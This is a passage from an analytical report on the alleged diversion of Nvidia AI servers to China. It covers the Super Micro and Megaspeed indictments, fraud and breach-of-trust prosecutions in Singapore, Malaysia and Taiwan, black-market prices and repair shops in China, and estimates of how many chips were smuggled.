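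Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel wrote in October that the judge had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have been postponed again. A week after that report, prosecutors gave the defense more to answer.

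On 8 December the court unsealed a superseding indictment, replacing the earlier one. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, as a defendant. It also names Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, but not as a defendant. Shao faces the same three conspiracy counts as Liaw and Chang, with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

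| Defendant | Alleged role | Response to the charges | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed orders and helped lift compliance holds | Pleaded not guilty | In court 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | Managed auditors' access, helped with false leases | None; a fugitive who lives in Taiwan | None |
| Sun | Brokered deals and relabeled replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts | Sentencing 8 September 2027 |
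| Shao | Paid for servers and arranged shipment to China | None; a fugitive, believed to be in China | None |

Super Micro says its own people deceived it. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company noted that it is not a defendant and described Chang as a sales manager rather than a general manager. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. A week later its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the company had cut ties with all three and that Liaw had left the board. Super Micro also appointed an acting chief compliance officer, and its independent directors began an inquiry into the alleged conduct and the company's trade-compliance program, with help from an outside law firm and a consultancy.

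Liang's account agrees with the prosecutors' at least on the compliance team, which the indictment treats as a victim of the deception. Super Micro later made a narrower claim, saying in August that its *current* senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader at the time, or anyone else who has since left.

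### Megaspeed's orders under other names

The new charges concern Megaspeed, a company that Super Micro's compliance staff put on hold around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and Associated Press (AP) reporting. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks and so did not count as a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

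If that message is genuine, it is among the most damaging public evidence against Liaw. Much of the March indictment leaves him room to argue that brokers and customers lied to him and that he wanted to believe them. That defense would be harder to make if he named the real buyer after hearing why it could not buy. Prosecutors also quote a message of about 1 April 2025 in which Liaw thanked Shao for bringing "big business". Later that month Shao sent him a group photograph that included Megaspeed's former chief executive.

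At the price of the Thai order, 1,000 servers would cost about $227 million. It is unclear from Inquisitr's account whether Super Micro filled the order. But the superseding indictment describes servers that reached China for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for them, arranged their shipment and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. The customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and the Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems.

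This allegation bears on Nvidia's argument, made in response to the Houston case, that China has more than enough domestic chips for military use. If prosecutors can prove that a conglomerate with military ties got servers this way, that argument would be much weaker, at least for 2024 and 2025. In that case, diversion would also have supplied a buyer who could not have got the servers legally.

The dates suggest that Megaspeed is not Company-1, though both are in Southeast Asia and appear in the same case. Company-1 was buying from Super Micro in its own name in the spring of 2025, and the auditors visited it as a customer in August. Megaspeed had been under a compliance hold since February and, by Sun's alleged account, was not a customer. They were probably separate channels that the same people at Super Micro allegedly served, with Company-1 as a plausible buyer on paper and Megaspeed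 as a buyer that had to be kept out of the records. If so, it would be a mistake to add Megaspeed's purchases to the $2.5 billion, or to assume that the figure includes them.

Megaspeed has said that it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It had been under public suspicion since at least October 2025, when the *New York Times*, in a headline that mentioned billions in sales, asked whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Liaw allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of the article, and Shao answered with a sobbing emoji. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, the newspaper reported on 8 December 2026, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. That claim rests on unnamed officials, and Oreskovic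 describes the new indictment as apparently the first official US allegation that ties Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold. Judging by the headline of a *Fortune* story of 3 December 2026 that Oreskovic links to, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Refusing to open a box does not prove diversion, since a company can have ordinary commercial reasons to leave new equipment sealed. But Nvidia was right to treat an incomplete check as a failed one, because inspectors cannot confirm what is in a sealed box, and Sun was allegedly packing replicas into Super Micro's own boxes in the Company-1 warehouse.

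This also explains how Huang could tell lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. A supplier can stop selling to a customer because it cannot confirm where the chips are, without learning where they went. Huang promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens with a "customer's customer's customer". This is a fair description of the alleged Megaspeed order. Nvidia's customer was Super Micro, which was to sell to the Japanese company, which was to buy for Shao, who was acting for Megaspeed. Megaspeed was thus four steps from Nvidia, and its customers in China were five steps away.

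Nvidia's distance from the buyers is less convincing as an excuse. The warning about Megaspeed came from compliance staff at Super Micro, which was one step from Nvidia in the supply chain and depends on it for GPUs. If Super Micro had passed the warning on at once, Nvidia could have acted in February or March instead of June. Company-1 was only two steps from Nvidia and was spending $2.5 billion. Nvidia could not have seen inside the warehouse from its own offices, but it could have asked Super Micro who was buying on that scale and what evidence there was of a data center.

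Another limit of a no-sell list is that it blocks only the names on it. In July 2025, the month after Nvidia listed Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. Prosecutors say Shao's companies served to hide Megaspeed's part in such orders. If so, anyone checking the order against the list would have found no match.

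Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former head also weakens Nvidia's account of the company. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025, and testified that it continued after Nvidia stopped shipping to the company. The new indictment neither names her nor accuses her of wrongdoing, although it refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match her description. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

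The listing suggests that the relationship did not stop Nvidia's staff from acting against Megaspeed, but the relationship does make the company's statement that it found no evidence of diversion harder to rely on. Nvidia had an interest in the sales, its chief executive had a personal tie to the customer's head, and an outsider cannot tell whether employees who knew or guessed about the tie checked Megaspeed as thoroughly as they would have checked other customers. AP reported that Huang resigned over the affair in November and that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. Nvidia has since announced a new compliance post, whose holder will report to both Huang and the board.

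### Labels, notice and the interests of the people checking

The August audit produced a count, and the preparations in December would make sense only if someone expected the inspectors to read labels. A serial number on a sticker is only what someone printed, so a non-working replica passes that kind of check as easily as a working server does. Inspectors would have exposed the replica by switching it on.

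The auditors would not have needed to test all 2,107 machines either. If a share *f* of the machines in a large warehouse is fake and an inspector picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If every machine is fake, one test is enough. If half are fake, five tests give a 97% chance, and if one in ten is fake, 29 tests give about 95%. The inspector has to choose the machines and needs a power supply that can run them. A server that starts up could still be a different server from the one on the invoice. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically, is meant to detect such a swap.

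If Sun was moving stickers the day before the Commerce visit, Company-1's side knew the date, although prosecutors have not explained how. US officials can't easily avoid giving some notice, because they have no right to enter a warehouse in another country. A seller, however, can make unannounced visits a condition of the sale. An unannounced visit would have been most useful in August, when somebody had to get thousands of replicas into place. By December the replicas already existed, and a day's warning was apparently enough to prepare the labels.

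The people with influence over the August audit also stood to gain from the sales. Liaw worked in business development and Chang ran a sales office. Allegedly, both could still work against the compliance team's holds, and Chang could help choose an auditor. The compliance staff seem to have had the right suspicions but too little authority. If sales executives had had no say over the holds, Company-1's orders might have stopped while Super Micro still had most of the servers.

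Independence alone would not have been enough. The Commerce inspectors had no stake in the sales but still depended on Company-1's side for access to the building and answers to their questions. Prosecutors say the supposed law-firm assistant who gave some of those answers was Sun.

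## Server diversion through Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Local police in Asia can search warehouses, which US officials cannot do there, and can also freeze bank accounts and detain people. But they need a breach of local law to act, and breaking a US export rule is not automatically a crime in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan. Singapore has therefore charged people with lying to server suppliers, and Taiwan has charged people with breach of trust and forgery. Malaysia has created its own permit requirement.

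### False statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were chief executive and head of sales at Aperia International, which bought servers. The third, Chinese national Li Ming, allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

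The charges concern what the defendants told the sellers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

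In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, defined fraud as making false statements that induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. On that definition, prosecutors must show that the accused made a statement they knew was false and that it mattered to the seller, but not that any chips reached China. Speaking a few days after the first charges, Shanmugam did not know how many servers there were or where they had gone after Malaysia, and said only that they might contain Nvidia chips.

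As in Houston, the investigation began with a tip. Local media linked the investigation to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that US officials suspected of using banned chips, but Shanmugam said the tip was anonymous, did not come from a government and had nothing to do with the US inquiry.

Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the transactions were worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer asked for proof of that amount, which is more than twice the Houston figure. Prosecutors first gave a server count on 13 November 2026, when they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies where Shi was a senior officer had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At the per-server price in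 the Thai order for 750 servers, 917 would cost about US$208 million, so they probably account for only part of the US$390 million, unless they were a more expensive model.

These resales could be the prosecution's best evidence. If Aperia resold the servers, it was not their end user, and prosecutors can show this from sales and bank records without finding out what happened in Malaysia. It would be hard to explain 41 transactions as a change of mind by a company that had honestly planned to keep its servers.

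The charges against Shi also show how a later buyer can be charged even if he told the supplier nothing. He is accused of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each of his charges carries up to 10 years in prison, and each fraud charge against the others carries up to 20.

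Singapore has charged five people and six companies, but the charges are still allegations. The first four people had not entered pleas as of 1 July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million), which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud.

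### The limits of Singapore's investigation

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Unilateral controls are those one country adopts alone, such as the US controls on AI chips. The ministry expects companies to take such controls into account, but Singapore's courts apply Singapore's statutes. If Aperia had told Dell that the servers were for a customer in China, Aperia would not have committed this fraud, though Dell would presumably have refused the order.

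Shanmugam also acknowledged a practical limit, saying "We have no visibility beyond our borders", and asked the United States and Malaysia for records. This limit affected the investigation of Megaspeed, the cloud company in the New York case. The police suspected false declarations about where servers would go after Malaysia but could not prove them from papers in Singapore. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former head had committed an offence over the declarations. The prime minister has confirmed that the investigation of the company itself continues (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

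Singapore's police have made much more progress on a lie about who would use the servers than on a possible lie about where the servers would go. In 2025 Singapore Customs was also investigating possible offences under the customs and import-export laws, but none of the charges the police have described since then are under those laws.

The ministry complains that Super Micro's cooperation was limited. It asked US authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI several times since that September, with little result. US prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own case against Super Micro's employees, which was secret until March 2026. But that would not explain why the ministry was still waiting that November. It is strange for the US government to withhold records about a US supplier when it wants Asian countries to do more about diversion.

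### Malaysia's permit for US chips

Malaysia is the next country on the route. Its trade ministry said in March 2025 that it was looking into the servers from Singapore (The Vibes, 2025). The published accounts of the Singapore case mention no charges in Malaysia.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that, effective immediately, anyone who exports, transships or moves US-origin high-performance AI chips through the country needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The chips were not yet on the act's list of controlled goods, so the ministry cited a catch-all provision, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused.

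A missing permit should be easier to prove than fraud. Prosecutors have to establish what the goods were, that they left or passed through the country, and that nobody had a permit for them. They don't have to prove that a supplier was deceived or obtain a US document showing what the buyer promised. But if the catch-all provision is the only legal basis, a defendant could argue that they had no reason to suspect misuse, and the case would again depend on what the defendant knew. Adding the chips to the list, which the ministry said it was considering, would remove most of that difficulty.

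The permit also addresses the gap that hampered Singapore's police, because exporters now have to tell the Malaysian government where the chips are going next. But smugglers will not apply for a permit, and a customs officer who sees a crate marked "adapters", as in the Houston case, has no reason to ask for one. In such cases the rule helps only after someone has found the chips. It also came too late for the Aperia servers, since the alleged fraud ended in February 2025.

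### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that exceeds the US ceiling for licensed sales to China. Eight are charged with breach of trust and document forgery over the exports, according to Taipei Times (2026). The ninth is charged over money that allegedly disappeared from a distributor, which is why some reports give eight defendants and others nine.

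Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story. At eight chips per server, about 590 B300s would have reached China. That is few compared with the New York case, but the allegations are more awkward for Nvidia because one of the accused is a manager at its Taiwan unit. Reports give only his family name, Chang, but he is not the Chang in the New York indictment, who worked for Super Micro. Two of the others accused in Taiwan worked for Super Micro.

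Nvidia and Super Micro had stricter checks here than Lenovo seems to have had in Houston. According to Focus Taiwan, a buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site. The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, was on the whitelist. Prosecutors say two men from the company wanted to resell the servers from the start. They also say the defendants knew that the data center they named, run by Chief Telecom, had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers.

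Chang and a Super Micro employee allegedly went ahead with the inspection, taking "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center and hiding from them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space (TNW, 2026). Chang then recorded the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

As with Company-1, the visitors might have detected the diversion without better equipment by asking about electricity. The 130 servers would have needed at least 1.3 megawatts, and the data center's operator could have told the visitors how much power Flying Tiger had reserved. Super Micro also delivered the servers in three phases, so it could have limited the loss to one batch by checking that the first was running before releasing the second.

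Jensen Huang told senators that diversion probably happens several customers away from Nvidia. But if the Keelung prosecutors are right, Nvidia had a chance to stop this order and its own employee let it through. As with the August 2025 audit of Company-1, a sales-side employee could influence the result of the check.

Diverting servers to China is profitable. A B300 server sells there for around $1 million, close to double the American price, according to TNW. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* reports that prosecutors estimate the illicit profit on the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 each. The price gap is nearly $500,000 per server, so other people in the chain may have taken much of the remainder.

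Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including Chang, whom they call the "key figure" in releasing the chips. Nvidia says it is working with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees, a claim that contrasts with Singapore's complaint. The reports include no verdicts.

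Sending the servers from Taiwan to China was not directly illegal under Taiwanese law, according to the Chinese-language news report *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026). Reports of the Keelung charges fit this account, since they mention only breach of trust and forgery, but several news outlets call the exports themselves illegal. The claim also rests on a single source, and Taiwan does have export controls. Its High Court (臺灣高等法院) has ruled on a Foreign Trade Act case against a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte that involved strategic high-tech goods. It is unclear whether those controls cover a B300 server. If they do, it is odd that the reports mention no export charge.

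### What each offence can reach

| Place | Offence | Main evidence | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | False statement to a supplier | Order papers, and proof that the buyer knew it was not the end user | Sales in which the supplier knew the truth |
| Malaysia | Moving US AI chips without a permit | What the goods were, and that they left or passed through without a permit | Goods under a false description that nobody opens |
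| Taiwan | Breach of trust and forged documents | Internal approvals, inspection reports and export papers | Schemes with no insider and no false papers |

Singapore's offence applies only if the seller asks who the end user is and the buyer lies. Dell, Super Micro and Asus ask largely because US law gives them a reason to. A false answer is a crime in Singapore, even though the export itself may not be. US rules therefore have some force in Singapore, but only through sellers' own checks.

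A dishonest supplier is a bigger problem for a fraud charge. In Tampa and Los Angeles the sellers are among the accused, so if they had sold to a Singapore company that knew the truth, nobody would have been defrauded. The New York case is harder to classify, because Liaw allegedly knew who the real buyer was while Super Micro's compliance staff did not. A Singapore court would have to decide whether Super Micro had been deceived.

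Taiwan's breach-of-trust offense covers some of these cases because it applies to people who betray an employer or client. But it requires harm to the employer's property or other interests, and the defense may argue that there was none because Nvidia and Super Micro were paid in full. Prosecutors could answer that an illegal diversion exposes both companies to US penalties and damages their reputations. Shanmugam's definition of fraud requires only that the lie changed what the seller did, so prosecutors would not have to prove harm.

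### Reputation and the cost to data centers

Singapore's ministers mostly describe the harm from diversion as damage to the country's reputation and access to technology. In January 2025, US lawmakers named Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing requirements for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore drew suspicion partly because customers there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026).

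Tan See Leng, then second trade minister, replied in parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The two figures are compatible, because a company can pay from Singapore for servers that go elsewhere. But 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, which was about $130 billion, is $1.3 billion, so the $390 million in the Aperia case could easily fit within the minister's figure.

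The US licence requirement of November 2026 covers Singapore and Malaysia despite the prosecutions. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that month that the two governments had agreed to keep talking about the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The requirement also covers Indonesia, where 50 of the Keelung servers allegedly went, but not Taiwan.

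The two kinds of rule affect data centers very differently. Malaysia requires a permit when chips leave or pass through the country, so an operator in Johor, the state next to Singapore where much of Malaysia's data-center industry is growing, needs no permit for servers it keeps. The US requires a licence before the chips arrive, which delays honest local buyers as well as dishonest ones. Because of the exemption for US-headquartered buyers, the licence requirement mainly affects local operators and other foreign companies.

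## Resale, repair and fake GPUs inside China, and estimates of the total

Traders have much less to hide once a smuggled server is in China. Buying, selling and repairing restricted Nvidia chips is legal there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. Sellers therefore advertise, and some public institutions publish what they have bought. Traders still avoid attention, and Reuters' sources would not give their names. But outsiders can see the trade inside China far better than the smuggling into it, so researchers have used it to estimate the total smuggled.

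### Restricted chips on open sale

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports finding 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards on three Chinese online platforms. Some sellers on one platform stated their stock, averaging about 1,200 GPUs for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If each of the 132 listings had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 GPUs, which seems to be how the paper arrives at an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

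That step is weak because sellers with large stocks have more reason to mention them, and several brokers may be advertising the same servers. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and think some listings are likely fake or offer counterfeit goods.

Newspapers found a market of similar size. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

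C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found public records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but these purchases, along with the military tenders that Reuters mentions, are evidence against Nvidia's claim that the Chinese military does not need its hardware.

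In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, reported 32 B300s in monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom (Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*). Lava could not tell where the chips physically were (Tom's Hardware, in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). China Telecom also operates abroad, so this is weaker evidence of smuggling than the headlines suggest.

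The *Financial Times* found much larger sales. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In May several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to companies that supply data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge, and put the sales over three months at more than $1 billion. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* quotes the newspaper as finding no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them.

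Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. This is plausible, since Reuters' sources said in the same month that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000), and $1 billion would buy about 19,000 chips at that price. These chips may overlap with the ones in the New York case, so adding the two figures would risk counting some chips twice. Many of Company-1's servers allegedly went to China in the same spring, and the *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Super Micro products.

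### Black-market prices since 2024

According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. The largest orders that journalists found suggest a bigger premium. One broker handled 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, and Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what server makers charged. Some of that money may have paid for networking equipment and installation, but the premium on big orders was probably still substantial.

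Buyers had good reason to pay more for a B200 server. In July 2025 it cost about three times as much as a server with eight H20s, which sold for more than 1 million yuan, but it had roughly 15 times the arithmetic speed.

Server prices then rose quickly. A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan ($560,000) at the end of 2025 and more than twice as much by June 2026, according to 何, who summarizes another *Financial Times* report. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000. On 9 November, Downing (2026) gave a price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack" in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. 方 (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that the price of a B300 server had reached $3 million by 3 December.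 That would be about six times the American price.

The last two figures look too high for ordinary sales. A rack can hold several servers, so one of the reports may have confused the two. The price is also hard to justify by rental income. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, so a server with eight of them running nonstop would earn about $504,000 a year. At that rate, a $3 million server would take about six years to pay for itself, before electricity. Chinese rents had risen by less than 10% since mid-November. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen had no B300 servers left and were steering buyers to H200s, H100s and A100s. The $3 million is probably an asking price at which few people buy.

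Even so, shortages and rising prices suggest that fewer servers are getting through. US enforcement may be one reason, but Beijing has also held up imports at customs, and the November rule on remote access pushed customers who had rented abroad back into the Chinese market. Higher prices make smuggling more profitable for anyone who still has a supply.

### Shenzhen's repair shops

By July 2025 around a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, BNN Bloomberg reports. Reuters spoke to two of them in Shenzhen, both of which mostly fixed H100s. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under data-center conditions. The other had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and could handle up to 200 a month.

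Repairs suggest that many more chips are in use, because only a small share of chips fail in any month. If each chip needs a repair every *T* years on average, a stock of *N* chips produces *N*/*T* repairs a year. Industry sources told Reuters that *T* is generally two to five years. The two firms together could repair 8,400 chips a year, which would imply a stock of about 17,000 to 42,000 chips.

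This rough figure could be too high, because 8,400 is the most the two firms said they could repair and some of the chips were A100s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until September 2022. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out the other ten or so firms and because most of the H100s were at most two years old, so many were still too new to need repair. The H100 is better evidence of smuggling than the A100, since the US banned its sale to China before it was launched. Every H100 repaired in Shenzhen must have got there by a route that the rules did not allow, unless its owner had sent it from abroad for repair.

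Nvidia says that only the company and its partners can provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without that support "is a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace these chips in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty of about three years.

The economic half of that argument is weak. One Shenzhen firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, and the other charged about a tenth of the GPU's original price. An extra 10% every few years would not deter someone who had already paid a large premium for the chip. The technical half is more convincing for large clusters, though a university with four servers could wait for its repairs. At Reuters' failure rates, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 170 to 420 repairs a month, which could take up most of the larger firm's capacity.

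### Fake and misdescribed GPUs

Most known fakes are gaming cards. Dealers have sold cards worn by years of cryptocurrency mining as new. They have also sold old, cheap cards altered to report a better model's name. The problem is common enough that GPU-Z, a free program that identifies graphics cards, has flagged fake Nvidia models since 2018. More recently, repair technicians have opened RTX 4090 cards, once Nvidia's best for gaming, and found the processor and memory missing.

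Demand for AI hardware probably explains many of the empty cards. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops that salvage parts from the broken boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand, and James reports that Chinese buyers are adapting gaming GPUs for AI work. A card rebuilt this way is not counterfeit if the seller describes it honestly, but anyone sold the leftover shell as a working card is cheated.

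The main investigations of the Chinese market do not describe any large trade in counterfeit data-center accelerators. But they focused on smuggling, so they could have missed some fakes, and some of the online listings may well have been fraudulent.

A fake accelerator would be hard to sell more than once. Nvidia's software identifies the chip and its memory, and a speed test takes minutes. A gaming card falsely identified as an H100 would still lack the H100's 80 gigabytes of very fast memory. A buyer spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on a server will normally want to see it run first, so a fraudulent seller would do better to take a deposit and deliver nothing.

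Age is much harder to check. A used H100 sold as new passes all these tests because it is a real H100. A buyer in China can hardly ask Nvidia for its warranty history. Chips that have run continuously for three years may be close to their first failure. Buyers who can't find B300s are turning to H100s and A100s, which probably makes this kind of fraud more tempting.

### How Grunewald and Fist arrived at 140,000 chips

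In October 2023 the best guess in an earlier paper, CNAS (2023), was that hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year, or possibly the low thousands. Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results. The steps were as follows:

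1. **Count the vendors.** The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double that, and used a 90% range of 38 to 150.
2. **Estimate each vendor's sales.** They assumed an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
3. **Add a second route.** Between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia might serve as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them.
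4. **Weight the routes.** They gave a 75% chance that only the small vendors mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The first two steps, the number of vendors and their monthly sales, account for most of the estimate. The geometric midpoint of the vendor range is about 75 vendors, and the midpoint of the sales range is about 130 chips a month per vendor. Over twelve months, that comes to about 118,000 chips.

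The range for the number of vendors spans a factor of four, but the range for sales per vendor spans a factor of nearly 60, so the total depends mainly on sales per vendor, for which there is little evidence. Grunewald and Fist's compilation of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per vendor per *year*, the bottom of their range. With 75 vendors, that would make 15,000 chips. They went higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few big dealers can dominate a market. That is a reasonable judgment, but their central figure is based more on it than on any count.

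Later cases suggest that they underrated the second route, because the two largest alleged schemes, those of Company-1 and Megaspeed, resemble it. But much of the buying in those cases happened in 2025, so a 20% chance may have been fair for 2024.

Others tend to leave out the uncertainty when they repeat the number. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion on a campaign page without giving the range for the number of chips.

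### Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a newer estimate in April 2026. It estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI blended two estimates to get this figure.

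The first starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lists a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up almost 90% of the total. Hao Global accounts for only 1,776 chips, the number believed, based on the plea agreement, to have reached China. That is about a quarter of what Hsu set out to buy.

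The Megaspeed entry is the weakest of the large ones. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. They could also have been in storage or on their way to a data center, so the simulation assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went there.

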